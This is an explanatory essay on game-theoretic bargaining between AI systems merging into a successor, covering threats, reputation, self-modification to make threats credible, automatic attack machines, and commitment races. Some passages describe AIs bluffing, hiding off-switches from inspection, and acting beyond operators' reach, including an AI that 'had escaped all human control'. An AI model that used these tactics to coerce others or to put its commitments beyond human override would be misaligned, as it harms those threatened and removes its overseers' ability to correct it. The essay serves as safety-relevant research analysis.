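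A self-cost also matters more when there are many targets. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman 2017), an earlier version of the paper, considers a regulator who expects a punishment worth a fraction c of the lost output for refusing approval without good reason. The regulator's share is then (1 − c)²/4. At c = 0.5 this is about 6%, a quarter of what the regulator gets without punishment. The same self-cost only halves the share of a regulator facing a single owner. With many owners, the punishment weakens the threat and also reduces the number of coalitions in which using it would make sense.

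Knowledge is worth less when more parties have it. In another of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, three firms can earn 4 in total, and the one that knows which technology the market will favour gets 1. If a fourth firm has the same knowledge, the two informed firms get 1/3 each instead of 1. The remaining 1/3 goes to a firm that lacks this knowledge but whose choice of technology decides whether the product works.

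Idle copies get nothing under the value, because of the null-player axiom, and they don't change anyone else's share, whereas Nash's rule would reward them. But the formula takes the list of parties as given. If nobody can check identities, one agent can pose as several, or several as one, depending on which gets a larger share. Copies that share a goal and always act together are in effect one party, so rivals would have good reason to insist on treating them as one.

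### When two parties do better without the third

The efficiency axiom assumes that all the parties reach a deal, but Kohlberg and Neyman note that this does not hold in some bargaining models. An example from Treutlein shows how a deal among three parties can fall apart. Parties A, B and C each choose one of the actions below. The numbers are each action's utilities for A, B and C, in that order, and each party's total is the sum of its utilities from all three chosen actions.

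| | Pursue own goal | Help A and B | Help everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| **B** | 0, 3, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| **C** | 0, 0, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Not available |

If each party pursues its own goal, each gets 3. No party can do better with a threat, because switching to another action would lower its own payoff and raise someone else's. Starting from these payoffs, Nash's rule gives a deal in which A and B help everyone two thirds of the time and only each other the rest, while C pursues its own goal. A and B each get 4.33, and C gets 5.67.

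A and B can get 5 each by cooperating without C, so both would rather leave the three-way deal. That deal gives the most to C, which contributes the least. Nash's rule can produce such a deal because it considers only what each party gets if nobody cooperates, not what two parties could get without the third. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also gives C the largest gain, and its deal is unstable too.

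Changing the weights would not remove the problem. The Nash deal corresponds to weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and a successor with those weights would give that deal the same score as the outcome in which A and B get 5 and C gets 3.

Game theorists call the set of stable deals the core. A deal is in the core if no group can leave and make all its members better off. The payoffs of 5, 5 and 3 are in the core, although C then gains nothing by joining. Treutlein proves that the core always contains at least one deal when utilities add up across the parties' actions, as they do here. The proof assumes that if a group leaves, the remaining parties may make efficient deals among themselves, including the deals that are worst for the group, but do not make threats.

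If the outsiders are instead expected to keep pursuing their own goals separately, the core can be empty. In another of Treutlein's examples, A and B get 5 each and C gets 15 when nobody cooperates. If A and B work together, they get 8 each and C gets only 5. C would refuse any deal that gives it less than 15, A and B would refuse any that gives them less than 8 each, and no available deal satisfies all three. But C can only count on 15 if A and B don't cooperate.

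Treutlein suggests giving each party a lower fallback, equal to the most it could get if the others made whichever deals were worst for it, again without threats. Some stable deal always gives every party at least this much, but Nash's rule may still pick an unstable deal. In the example with payoffs of 5, 5 and 3, each party's fallback is still 3, so the rule selects the same deal as before.

*Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities* (Montero, 2021) studies a model in which the parties propose coalitions in random order. If they all immediately agree to form a single coalition, their expected payoffs must be in the core of a related game that assigns each coalition its equilibrium payoff. The coalitions that form can be inefficient even if merging is profitable for every set of coalitions.

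Stability also depends on what a party does when the others leave it out. In the example with two producers and a free weapon, AIs 1 and 2 get a total of 1.33 when all three bargain together. If AI 3 attacks whenever they exclude it, they would get only 1 without it, so they accept the deal. If AI 3 would not attack, they can exclude it and keep the full 2, so the only stable deal gives AI 3 nothing.

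## Why a threat would be believed

In Treutlein's game, AI 2 gets a better deal by committing to an attack that would give it a payoff of 2 if talks failed, although pursuing its own goal would give it 3. Once talks have failed, the attack can no longer improve the deal and would only lower AI 2's payoff. If AI 1 knows this, it can refuse AI 2's terms and expect no attack. Nash's threat game avoids this problem because each party binds itself before talks begin and cannot change its mind.

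Harsanyi counted both enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats as features of cooperative games, but one can exist without the other. A court will enforce a contract of sale, but it won't make someone carry out a threat to burn down a shop. AIs that want to merge need enforceable agreements, but that doesn't settle whether they could also make irrevocable threats.

In the Nobel seminar that Kuhn and colleagues recorded, Harsanyi credited Selten with a stricter test for equilibria, called subgame perfection. A Nash equilibrium can contain irrational strategies that go unnoticed because nobody ever has to act on them. Subgame perfection requires each player's plan to be its best choice at every point in the game, even points that play never reaches. If AI 2 is free to change its mind, a plan to demand 4.75 and attack if refused fails this test, because AI 2 would do better not to attack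 after a refusal. Selten remarked in 1964 that Schelling had raised important questions about how people commit themselves to promises and threats, and that cooperative game theory had assumed those questions away.

### Binding deals without binding threats

Suppose the AIs can enforce a merger agreement but cannot bind themselves to threats. If talks fail, AI 1 plays row 2 and AI 2 plays column 2, so the disagreement point is (3, 3) and Nash's rule selects (4, 4) with weights of 1:1. With binding threats, the deal was (2.5, 4.75) and the weights were 1:2. AI 2's ability to commit therefore raises its own payoff by 0.75 and lowers AI 1's by 1.5.

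The same change would protect the AI that values ancient forests. In that example, attacking after talks fail would leave the attacker 2 units worse off, so neither AI would attack. Both fallbacks would stay at 40, and each AI would get 50 units of the successor's resources, instead of the 36.5 and 63.5 they got with binding threats.

Some threats are believable without commitment. The hot-dog vendor who would sell at the beach if there were no deal makes more money there than at the airport, so the other vendor has no reason to doubt the threat, and it keeps its full effect on the deal. Without commitment, parties can still use the harm they would do in pursuing their own interests, but not harm they would do only to influence the bargaining.

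In *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, Houba and Bolt (1997) modelled parties who take turns making offers, with a risk that talks break down between offers. They looked for the subgame-perfect equilibria of Nash's game in this form, both with and without commitment to threats. The results differed from those of the standard models. Houba and Bolt could recover the original results by adding assumptions, and they concluded that the standard analysis makes these assumptions implicitly. Nash's solution therefore requires more than rational parties who can enforce their deals.

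A party that cannot commit to a threat in advance may still have a reason to carry it out if bargaining goes on for a long time. A union that strikes between wage offers loses pay every day, but it may expect worse offers from then on if it goes back to work. However, many different expectations can sustain themselves in this way. Abreu and Pearce cite models of this kind from the early 1990s that have a multitude of subgame-perfect equilibria, many with long delays before agreement, even though the parties have no secrets from each other.

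### A threat that is only half believed

AI 1 may be unsure whether AI 2 would attack. Suppose both AIs think that if talks fail, AI 2 would play column 3 with probability q and column 2 otherwise. Failed talks then leave AI 1 with an average of 3 − 6q and AI 2 with an average of 3 − q. Up to q = 25%, Nash's rule still selects (4, 4), because that deal is at a corner of the frontier. Above 25%, AI 1 gets 4.5 − 2q. The deal is (3.5, 4.25) at 50% and (2.5, 4.75) at 100%, the same as in the threat game.

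If the parties can pay each other, the frontier of possible agreements has no corner, so even a threat that is unlikely to be carried out is worth something. A threat to do D of damage at a cost of c to the threatener is worth q(D − c)/2, where q is the probability that it would be carried out. For example, a threat to do $1,000 of damage at a cost of $200 is worth $400 if it is certain to be carried out and $200 if the chance is one half.

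A party would therefore like the other side to think it is the kind of agent that carries out its threats. It may be able to create that impression even if it isn't.

### Pretending to be inflexible

In Abreu and Pearce's model, neither party can bind itself to a threat, but there is a small chance that either will stick to a fixed plan whatever happens. A rational AI 2 will attack while it waits for AI 1 to give in, because stopping would reveal that it is flexible. Abreu and Pearce prove that when both parties have fixed demands and actions, the first to reveal that it is flexible does no better than if it had accepted the other's terms.

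The bargaining goes as follows:

1. Each party announces a demand and the action it will take while waiting. An inflexible party announces its true plan, and a rational party chooses a plan to imitate.
2. If the demands conflict, each rational party waits and may give in at any moment. It gives in at a rate that makes the other side indifferent between accepting now and waiting a little longer.
3. The longer a party holds out, the more likely it is to be inflexible. This reputation grows at the rate at which the other side expects the party to give in, which allows for the chance that it never will.
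4. Both reputations must reach certainty at the same moment. If one party's reputation grows too slowly for that, the party gives in at the very start with some probability. If it then turns out not to have given in, its reputation jumps by enough to catch up.

To calculate the rates for Treutlein's game, we treat the payoffs as yearly amounts and assume a 5% interest rate. AI 2 again demands 4.75 and attacks while it waits, and AI 1 holds out for (4, 4). AI 1 loses 5.5 a year by waiting, but if AI 2 gives in, AI 1 gains 1.5 a year forever, which is worth 1.5/0.05 = 30 today. AI 1 therefore breaks even if AI 2 gives in at a rate of 5.5/30, or about 18% a year. AI 2 loses 2 a year by waiting and would gain 0.75/0.05 = 15 if AI 1 gave in, so it breaks even if AI 1 gives in at a rate of 2/15, or about 13% a year.

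AI 2's reputation therefore grows faster, and AI 1 has to make up the difference at the start. How likely it is to give in immediately depends on the initial probability that a party with such a plan is inflexible, which we take to be the same for both:

| Initial probability of inflexibility | Chance that a rational AI 1 gives in almost at once | Expected payoff of a rational AI 2 facing it |
|---|---|---|
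| 1 in 100 | 72% | 4.54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 85% | 4.64 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98% | 4.73 |

AI 1 gives in more readily when AI 2 is less likely to be inflexible. This is because a smaller reputation takes longer to build up, so if AI 2's reputation grows faster, it has more time to get ahead.

Unlike in Nash's threat game, the parties here sometimes carry out their threats. In the row for 1 in 1,000, AI 1 has a 15% chance of not giving in at the start. If it does not, the AIs play row 2 and column 3 against each other for about three years on average before one accepts the other's terms. Such fights become rarer as the probability of inflexibility approaches zero.

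A party could try to do better by imitating someone greedier. Suppose AI 2 demands 5, the most it can get from any deal, and AI 1 asks for only its 2.5 from the threat game. By waiting, AI 2 now loses 2.75 a year for a chance to gain only 0.25 a year, so AI 1 has to give in at a rate of 55% a year to keep AI 2 waiting. AI 2 has to give in at only 50% a year to keep AI 1 waiting. AI 1's reputation therefore grows faster, and AI 2 is now more likely to give in at the start. Abreu and Pearce prove that a party that demands its payoff from Nash's threat game and uses its Nash threat always builds its reputation faster than an opponent who follows a fixed plan and asks for more than their own Nash payoff. Each party can therefore secure almost its Nash payoff, and since these payoffs are on the Pareto frontier, neither can get much more.

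The result also holds when inflexible plans change over time, for example by setting a deadline after which an offer gets worse. If AI 2 is about to lower its offer, AI 1 will let the deadline pass only if AI 2 is likely enough to give in at that moment. If AI 2 is expected to improve its offer, AI 1 stops accepting until the improvement arrives. With an interest rate of 5% and the attack under way, a promised rise from 2 to 2.4 would stop AI 1 from accepting for about a year and a half beforehand. These pauses hurt the party making the offers, since it keeps losing from its own threat while neither side gives in. Abreu and Pearce show that elaborate timing gives a party no lasting advantage over an opponent who keeps to the simple Nash plan.

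This result depends on both AIs being equally patient. If AI 1's interest rate were 3% and AI 2's were still 5%, AI 2 would need to give in at a rate of only 11% a year to keep AI 1 waiting. That is slower than AI 1's 13%, so AI 2 would lose the advantage it had with these demands. An AI that cares about the far future almost as much as the present could therefore resist threats that would defeat a less patient one.

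The model also assumes that harm continues until there is a deal. Once an attacker has burned down an ancient forest, the victim has no reason to give in to save it. To keep the harm going, the attacker would have to burn the forest a little at a time, leaving less to threaten as it went.

Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, returned to Nash's original two-stage game and worked out a suggestion he made but did not pursue for choosing among its equilibria. They then applied similar reasoning to games that go on indefinitely and allow contracts. They argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in these games than in Nash's, and that the analysis extends to games in which the parties' actions change the situation they face later. This extension matters for AI systems because an attack during talks could change how much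 each side can do next.

### When an inflexible party might turn out to be soft

In the 2007 model, inflexible parties announce their plans truthfully, so anyone who announces a tough plan must be either truly tough or a rational imitator. *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts* (Wolitzky 2011) drops the assumption of truthful announcements. There, a party that looks tough may instead be soft, starting with the same demand and action but programmed to give in at some point.

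Wolitzky's example is a prisoner's dilemma. If both parties cooperate, each gets 1. If neither does, both get 0, and if only one does, it gets −1 and the other gets 3. In the simplest case, there is only one possible inflexible type, which refuses to cooperate and never accepts less than 1. Two rational parties then get exactly 1 each, however likely this type is. Either could imitate the inflexible type, and the other would gain nothing by waiting, because neither an inflexible party nor an imitator would ever settle for less.

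Now suppose that only one in ten of the inflexible parties is tough and the rest are soft. In Wolitzky's model, a rational party can also prove at the start that it is rational. If AI 2 offers no such proof, AI 1 concludes that it is facing an inflexible party, probably a soft one, and demands the whole surplus, which is 2. Soft parties give in at just the rate that makes it worthwhile for AI 1 to wait. The longer AI 2 holds out, the more convinced AI 1 becomes that AI 2 is tough. At an interest rate of 5%, AI 1 becomes certain after about 46 years and accepts a payoff of 1.

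This makes pretending to be tough unattractive. A rational AI 2 that tried it against a rational AI 1 would get nothing for 46 years and then 1 a year, which is worth only as much as 0.1 a year from the start. It would do better to prove that it is rational and accept any deal worth more than 0.1 a year. The same is true of AI 1, so they could settle on any division of the 2 a year that gives each of them more than 0.1. Which division they reach depends on what they expect of each other.

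The soft type can have an effect even when it is less than nine times as common as the tough one. If the two are equally common, pretending is worth 0.5, and any division between 0.5 and 1.5 is possible. Wolitzky proves a similar result for a broad class of games. Given any set of inflexible types, he can shift some of their probability to soft types, without changing the total, so that almost every efficient deal that gives each party more than it could guarantee itself becomes an equilibrium. The soft types must be more than a tiny minority of the inflexible ones, and Wolitzky says his result does not show that the earlier one is sensitive to small changes. It shows that predicting the deal requires knowing the relative frequencies of the inflexible types as well as which types are possible.

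Nobody has a record from which to estimate how common each type is among AI systems. There is reason to think soft types would be common, because an AI might refuse every offer and attack until its human operators noticed and overruled it. To its opponent, this AI would look tough until the operators stepped in. An opponent that expected them to step in would keep waiting, so an AI would gain little by imitating toughness. An AI that had escaped all human control would be harder to mistake for a soft type.

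Wolitzky also finds that the outcome can become predictable again when one party is much more patient than the other. The more patient party can get almost its best possible deal by demanding it and doing the most harmful thing available while it waits, provided there is some chance that it is an inflexible type committed to that plan.

### How an AI could bind itself

An AI that could rewrite itself could change its own preferences or rules so that it really would carry out a threat, and would then have no need to bluff.

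A new rule would not be enough if the AI could delete it later. Suppose AI 2 adds the instruction "attack if talks fail" but keeps its original goal and the ability to edit itself. After talks fail, it would want to remove the instruction. To avoid this, it could change what it wants. There are two ways to do this in Treutlein's game, and they lead to different deals:

- AI 2 could make itself dislike backing down, so that playing column 2 after failed talks would be worth less than the 2 it gets from attacking. The disagreement point would be (−3, 2), as in Nash's threat game, and the deal would be (2.5, 4.75).
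- AI 2 could make itself enjoy attacking, so that column 3 would be worth 3.1 to it. The disagreement point would be (−3, 3.1), and the deal would be (2, 5), the best AI 2 can get.

The second change makes the threat credible, and AI 2 would no longer see carrying it out as a loss to itself. The change is also riskier by AI 2's original standards. If a technical fault made the talks fail, AI 2 would attack willingly, and the result would be worth only 2 by those standards.

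AI 2 could instead keep its goals unchanged and prepare the attack before talks begin. People who threaten weak lawsuits can use a similar tactic. Going to trial would cost such a plaintiff more than the case is worth, but a plaintiff who has already paid a lawyer a nonrefundable fee has less to lose by going ahead. Suppose the one unit that AI 2 loses by attacking is spent entirely on preparation, and AI 2 spends it before talks begin. If talks then fail, attacking and not attacking are worth the same to AI 2. If it would attack in that case, Nash's rule gives AI 1 a payoff of 2 and AI 2 a payoff of 5. Subtracting the unit already spent leaves AI 2 with 4, the same as it would have got with no threat. In this game the tactic would only hurt AI 1, though it could benefit AI 2 if an attack took less to prepare.

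The most direct way for AI 2 to make its threat believable is to build a separate machine that would attack if there were no agreement by a certain date. AI 2 would be unable to stop the machine, but could keep its own original goals and remain free to negotiate. Similarly, the United States stationed troops in Western Europe during the Cold War so that a Soviet invasion would have to kill Americans. The troops made it more likely that the United States would fight, but its leaders would still have had to decide to, whereas a machine with no other goals would attack automatically.

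A machine built to carry out a threat would never give in, unlike a rational party that is only pretending to be committed. If both AIs built one and their demands conflicted, neither could prevent the fight. A machine could also mistake a deal with unexpected terms for a refusal. These risks are a reason to write exceptions into the machine's instructions, but the other side could exploit each exception.

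### Whether verifying a merger would also verify a threat

Building such a machine changes the deal only if AI 1 knows about it and believes it works. AIs that merge also have to check each other's work, so AI 1 might be able to use the same methods to check the machine.

A merger requires checking only a new system as it is being built, because the original AIs shut down. Dai thought this was easier than checking an AI that already exists, which AI 1 would have to do if AI 2 threatened to attack on its own account. AI 2 could show AI 1 source code that contained the threat, but it would also have to prove that it was running that code. If AI 2 is a neural network, it might not have any readable instruction to show. AI 1 could put a copy of AI 2 through simulated talks that fail and see how often it attacks, but the copy might behave differently if it could tell that it was being tested.

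The separate machine avoids this problem. AI 2 could build it in the same place as the planned successor, where AI 1 could inspect it with the same tools. AI 1 would need to check these points:

- The machine will attack if there is no deal.
- It will stop if there is one. Otherwise AI 1 would gain nothing by giving in.
- AI 2 has no hidden way to switch it off.

Checking the machine's instructions is the same kind of task as checking a successor's goal. To rule out a hidden off-switch, AI 1 would have to know a lot about everything else AI 2 controls. A merger requires similar knowledge, because each side has to check that the other has not kept back resources or a copy of itself. Two AIs that could check this well enough to merge safely could probably also make credible threats. It would be hard to stop a method that let AIs trust each other's promises this fully from working for threats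 too.

AI 1 gains from being able to inspect the successor, since otherwise it could not risk a merger. But it would be better off if AI 2 could not prove a threat, because AI 2 would then have less reason to make one. AI 1 could therefore offer to share inspection tools only for use on the successor. That limit would be hard to enforce if AI 2 simply built its machine in full view. Once the machine existed, AI 1 would want to know whether it worked, because it would lose 5.5 by ignoring a real threat.

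Readable code would also make bluffing harder. Wolitzky points out that a rational party cannot imitate an inflexible one that can prove its type. If every inflexible AI could show its code, other AIs would conclude that an AI that refused was probably soft or bluffing. The reputation that Abreu and Pearce describe would then help little, because it depends on an opponent being unable to tell a bluffer from an inflexible party. To benefit from a threat, an AI would have to actually bind itself to carry it out, and it would want to do so before the other AI had bound itself to refuse.

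## Races to commit first

In Nash's threat game, a party neither gains nor loses by committing to a threat first, because the parties' interests are directly opposed at that stage and each has a single threat that guarantees its equilibrium payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, a player who has to show their hand first loses.

The order in which the parties commit matters once they can also bind themselves to demands, because a party can then rule out the deal that Nash's rule would select. Suppose that in Treutlein's game, AI 2 commits first, binding itself to accept no less than 5 and to attack if AI 1 refuses. AI 1 gets 2 by accepting and −3 by refusing, so it accepts (2, 5). Now suppose AI 1 commits first, binding itself to demand just under 4.5 and to play row 2 if AI 2 refuses. AI 2 gets slightly more than 3 by accepting. If it refuses, it gets 3 by playing column 2 or 2 by attacking,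 so it accepts. Each AI therefore does better by committing first. The successor would count AI 1's utility twice as heavily as AI 2's if AI 1 commits first, and at most half as heavily if AI 2 does.

If each AI commits before it learns what the other has done, no deal satisfies both commitments. They end up with (−3, 2), and each would have done better by giving in.

The likely victim of a threat also has a reason to commit first. If AI 1 had already committed to refusing any demand backed by a threat of attack, and AI 2 knew this, AI 2 would lose by committing to attack if refused.

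### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, described how rational agents could get caught in such a race. He considers agents he calls consequentialists, which choose actions only for their expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent is a bully, he argues, because it will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It is also a coward, because it adapts to whatever incentives others have set up, even if they did so by making threats. Concern for its reputation can stop it from giving in, as when a child refuses to hand over lunch money because the bully would be back the next day. Kokotajlo thinks this protection fails when the stakes are high enough or when reputation counts for little.

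A standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver must then swerve or crash. If both throw out their steering wheels at once, they crash.

Which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other when it makes its choice, not on clock time. An AI built in 2040 could commit before one built in 2030 if it fixed its policy without learning anything about the older AI, and the older AI studied the newer one before fixing its own policy.

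Consequentialist AIs are under pressure to commit before thinking. A capable AI might work out much of what another AI will do just by reasoning about it. But if a consequentialist works out that the other side has bound itself to a demand, it will give in. It can avoid this by committing before it has thought very far. Kokotajlo accepts that an AI would also have reasons to learn more before doing anything drastic, but he thinks the pressure to go first would make it commit much sooner than is best for everyone. An AI might therefore make its most important commitments while it was still less capable than it would later become.

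In his example of how this could go wrong, two AIs think briefly about game theory, and each modifies itself to punish anyone who bullies it. One counts any demand for more than the Nash solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in an all-out war. On the quarter-circle frontier from earlier, with fallbacks of 0 and −0.5, the two rules differ by only about 0.04 of utility for party 1 and 0.05 for party 2. If party 1 has committed to the Nash deal and party 2 to the Kalai–Smorodinsky deal, party 1 loses 0.764 by refusing the other's deal, and party 2 loses 1.093.

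Kokotajlo argues that threats and costly fights, though fairly rare among people today, may not be as rare among AIs. He says an AI could commit itself to carrying out a devastating punishment just by changing its code, which people can't do, and that some AIs would be harder to retaliate against than any human. He described his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", though in later notes he wrote that the argument had stood the test of time.

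One objection is that a commitment only works if the other side sees it. In Chicken, a driver can wear a blindfold, which gives the opponent no reason to throw out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo answers that wearing a blindfold is itself a commitment. The driver has decided to act on prior guesses whatever the other driver does, so two drivers who guess wrongly can still crash.

### How often the parties clash

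A simple game shows how the losses from a clash affect the decision to commit. Two AIs bargain over a surplus of 1. If neither commits to a demand, each gets 0.5. If only one commits, it gets 0.8 and the other gets 0.2.

An AI can gain more by committing early than by continuing to think. Suppose that if both AIs studied the problem for longer, they would find a better design for their successor, worth 1.5, and each would get 0.75. An AI that committed immediately, while the other was still studying, would get 0.8.

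If neither AI can see what the other has done, the result depends on what happens when both commit. Suppose a clash gives both x, and each AI commits with probability p. Committing is worth 0.8(1 − p) + xp on average, and holding back is worth 0.5(1 − p) + 0.2p. In the symmetric equilibrium these are equal, which gives

p = 0.3/(0.5 − x)

If a clash leaves both AIs with nothing (x = 0), each commits with probability 0.6, they clash 36% of the time, and each expects a payoff of 0.32. If a clash leaves each with −1 (x = −1), each commits with probability 0.2, they clash only 4% of the time, and each expects 0.44. Heavier threats therefore make both AIs better off here, because they deter commitment enough to outweigh the greater harm from a clash. The game also has two equilibria in which one AI always commits and the other never does.

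This result assumes that the AIs decide by comparing payoffs. An AI might instead commit because of a fault in its training or a mistaken argument, and a worse punishment does not make such mistakes rarer. Suppose each AI has a fixed chance of committing by mistake, both AIs know this chance, and an AI that makes no mistake decides by calculation. As long as mistakes are rare, the calculating AIs commit less often, and the total probability that an AI commits stays the same. Once the chance of a mistake exceeds the equilibrium probability, the calculating AIs never commit, and the total probability equals the chance of a mistake.

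| Chance of committing by mistake | Clashes when a clash pays 0 | Average payoff | Clashes when a clash pays −1 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 0.32 | 4% | 0.44 |
| 20% | 36% | 0.32 | 4% | 0.44 |
| 40% | 36% | 0.32 | 16% | 0.26 |
| 60% | 36% | 0.32 | 36% | −0.04 |

When the mistake rate exceeds about 35%, the heavier threat leaves the AIs worse off on average, even though they clash less often. At 60%, it prevents no clashes and only makes them more damaging.

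### Economic models of committing to a demand

Economists have studied this problem since Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to make concessions. Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) turned the idea into a formal model. Two parties each announce a demand. If the demands are incompatible, each privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so. Crawford showed that if large losses from backing down are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some risk that the parties fail to agree. Each party has reason to demand a lot when it thinks the other will probably be able to back down.

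Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, reproduces the result in a simpler model, where a party that backs down loses either nothing or more than the whole surplus. If the probability q of the larger loss is less than one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. For any q, there is an equilibrium in which the parties fail to agree with probability q², which is 9% when q is 30% and 81% when q is 90%.

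In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) let each party attempt a binding commitment at a small cost. If attempts never fail, the model has three possible outcomes. One party takes the whole surplus in two of them, and the third has a high probability of conflict. If attempts succeed only with probability q, the only possible outcome is that both parties demand everything, and conflict occurs with probability q².

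Unreliable commitments make the clash harder to avoid because trying to commit is worthwhile whatever the other side does. Suppose each side can try to commit to taking the whole surplus, which is worth 1. Attempts succeed half the time, and the two sides split the surplus equally if neither is bound. If your opponent tries and you don't, you get 0 half the time and 0.5 the other half, an average of 0.25. If you both try, you get 1 in the quarter of cases where only you are bound, 0.5 in the quarter where neither is, and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.375. If your opponent doesn't try, trying raises your average from 0.5 to 0.75. Both of you therefore try, and each gets 0.375 on average instead of the 0.5 you would have had if neither had tried.

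Damage from a clash can deter attempts to commit first, but the damage must be greater when attempts are less likely to succeed. In the example, if the opponent also tries to commit, trying stops being worthwhile once a clash would harm each party by more than half the surplus. If attempts succeed only one time in ten, the harm to each party would have to exceed 4.5 times the surplus. An AI's commitments would be weak in this way if its operators might override it or if its changes to its own code might not last.

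*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, which builds on this work, notes that the clash also depends on the parties being able to attempt commitments only before talks begin. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) allow new commitments during talks and let old ones lapse at random. The parties start with incompatible demands and wait until one side's commitment lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the final terms are.

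Dutta finds that disagreement can disappear if both sides learn what they would lose by backing down before deciding whether to do it. He has in mind public disputes, such as the activist Anna Hazare's campaign to make the Indian government adopt his version of an anti-corruption bill. Hazare would have lost credibility with a huge following by backing down, and the government, which had less public sympathy to lose, gave way. If the loss from backing down can take any value in a range, a larger demand makes the other side less likely to concede. If you demand 0.9 of the surplus, your opponent gets only 0.1 by conceding and will refuse if backing down would lose them more than that. If you demand 0.6, your opponent will concede unless the loss is above 0.4. Dutta proves that disagreement can't be part of any equilibrium when both sides face the same uncertain loss and observe it with a tiny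 error.

Dutta also finds that disagreement returns when the cost of backing down is either zero or prohibitive. An AI that has either locked its code or left it open to change looks more like one of these cases than like a politician who could lose a few votes by backing down, so his reassuring result is hard to apply to AIs.

The strength of commitments also affects which deal the parties reach, and so the successor's weights. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* shows that as both parties' power to commit shrinks to zero, the outcome approaches the generalised Nash solution, in which each party's gain counts according to its bargaining strength. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* studies parties who find it costly to concede and who would abandon a plan if another suited them both better. They agree immediately, and as the cost of conceding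 becomes very high, they reach the Kalai solution, which fixes the ratio between their gains. With a ratio of one to one, this is the equal-gains rule, which gave party 1 a larger weight than Nash's rule did in the quarter-circle example.

With more than two parties, the voting rule affects whether bargaining is efficient. In the model in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, each party can declare a minimum it will accept, and the declaration binds it with some probability. If a deal needs everyone's consent, an inefficient equilibrium always exists. Efficient equilibria also exist, but only if declarations are likely enough to bind and there are few enough parties. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient. A merger resembles the unanimous case, because no AI has to hand over its resources unless it agrees.

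People who can commit behave less aggressively than these models predict. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs of people divide €12. One person proposed a division, and if the other rejected it, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit to a minimum. A selfish responder should demand €10, but most committed to about half the money. When both people could commit at the same time, they stayed even closer to an equal split. In late rounds, nearly every pair in both versions reached a deal, while pairs who could not commit still lost money to rejected offers. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity fit the results best. An AI would behave the same way only if it had similar concerns or expected others to have them.

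### Whether advanced AI systems would avoid the race

Some decision theorists think a race occurs only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. On this view, a capable AI would refuse unfair demands often enough to make them unprofitable, so nobody would gain by committing first.

Kokotajlo largely agrees about agents that deserve to be called rational, but notes that such an agent is not a consequentialist in his sense. He is less confident that the AIs people build will behave this way. Under standard accounts of rationality, an agent should choose its best response to what others do. Developers might build this in, or an AI might pick it up early from its surroundings. By the time the AI could change itself into something wiser, it might already be in the race to commit first.

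Dai doubts that the problem has a good solution even in theory. He has worked on it on and off since 2009, and thinks he and others got stuck at about the same place. People can describe a sensible reply to an unfair demand in one game, but Dai does not know how to generalize it into a decision theory. He finds it equally plausible that every agent will simply try to win the race by being as clever as it can, or that agents will mix racing with trade. He also worries about AIs that learn from humans or defer to them, because people often give in to threats, and governments negotiate with terrorists.

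Kokotajlo's reply is that society mostly functions anyway. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. He expects AIs to do better than humans at this, for two reasons:

- A party gains by committing to exploit others only if it expects them to give in. If it expects many of them to have defences, the same commitment leads to expensive fights and may unite the others against it.
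- An agent that understands the race has a reason to stop being a consequentialist, and few agents start out as one, since evolution or training has usually given them some resistance to exploitation.

Dai thinks the comparison with human society is too optimistic. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and willing to work, but an AI could demand that its victims build a new AI with its goals and hand over control.

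Anthony DiGiovanni, who researches bargaining between AIs, questions whether defences against exploitation would work reliably. They deter a party that adapts to them, but a party may have bound itself earlier for the same reason the defender did, believing that it would lose bargaining power if it compromised. Carrying out its commitment would hurt it, but making the commitment may have looked like a good bet at the time. Kokotajlo accepts that an agent that never gives in can still suffer attacks that benefit nobody. Both expect such attackers to be uncommon, but neither thinks this settles the matter.

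A more optimistic post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be under no time pressure. It considers AIs that are too far apart to communicate and instead learn about each other by running simulations. Each AI can think for as long as it likes, provided it fixes its commitment before it simulates the other and does not become too complex for the other to simulate. Both would therefore have time to choose moderate demands.

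The post also proposes a way to limit the damage if the demands overlap slightly. Suppose each AI demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each ends up with 47%. In general, if both demand m points more than half, each ends up with 50 − 3m. Demands of 60% would leave both with 20%, so the scheme works only if the AIs guess each other's demands fairly closely.

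Three days after giving his solution a 75% chance of working, the post's author found what he called a potentially fatal flaw. An AI could add an exception to its policy and give in to any party that had bound itself before it could learn of the exception. By the post's reasoning, the AI would lose nothing by this, because such parties could not have acted in response to the exception. But if AIs make that exception, parties gain by committing before they can learn of it, and the race to commit first returns. AIs negotiating a merger would also be in contact, which makes it harder for each to put off learning what the other has done.

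### The limits of updateless decision theory

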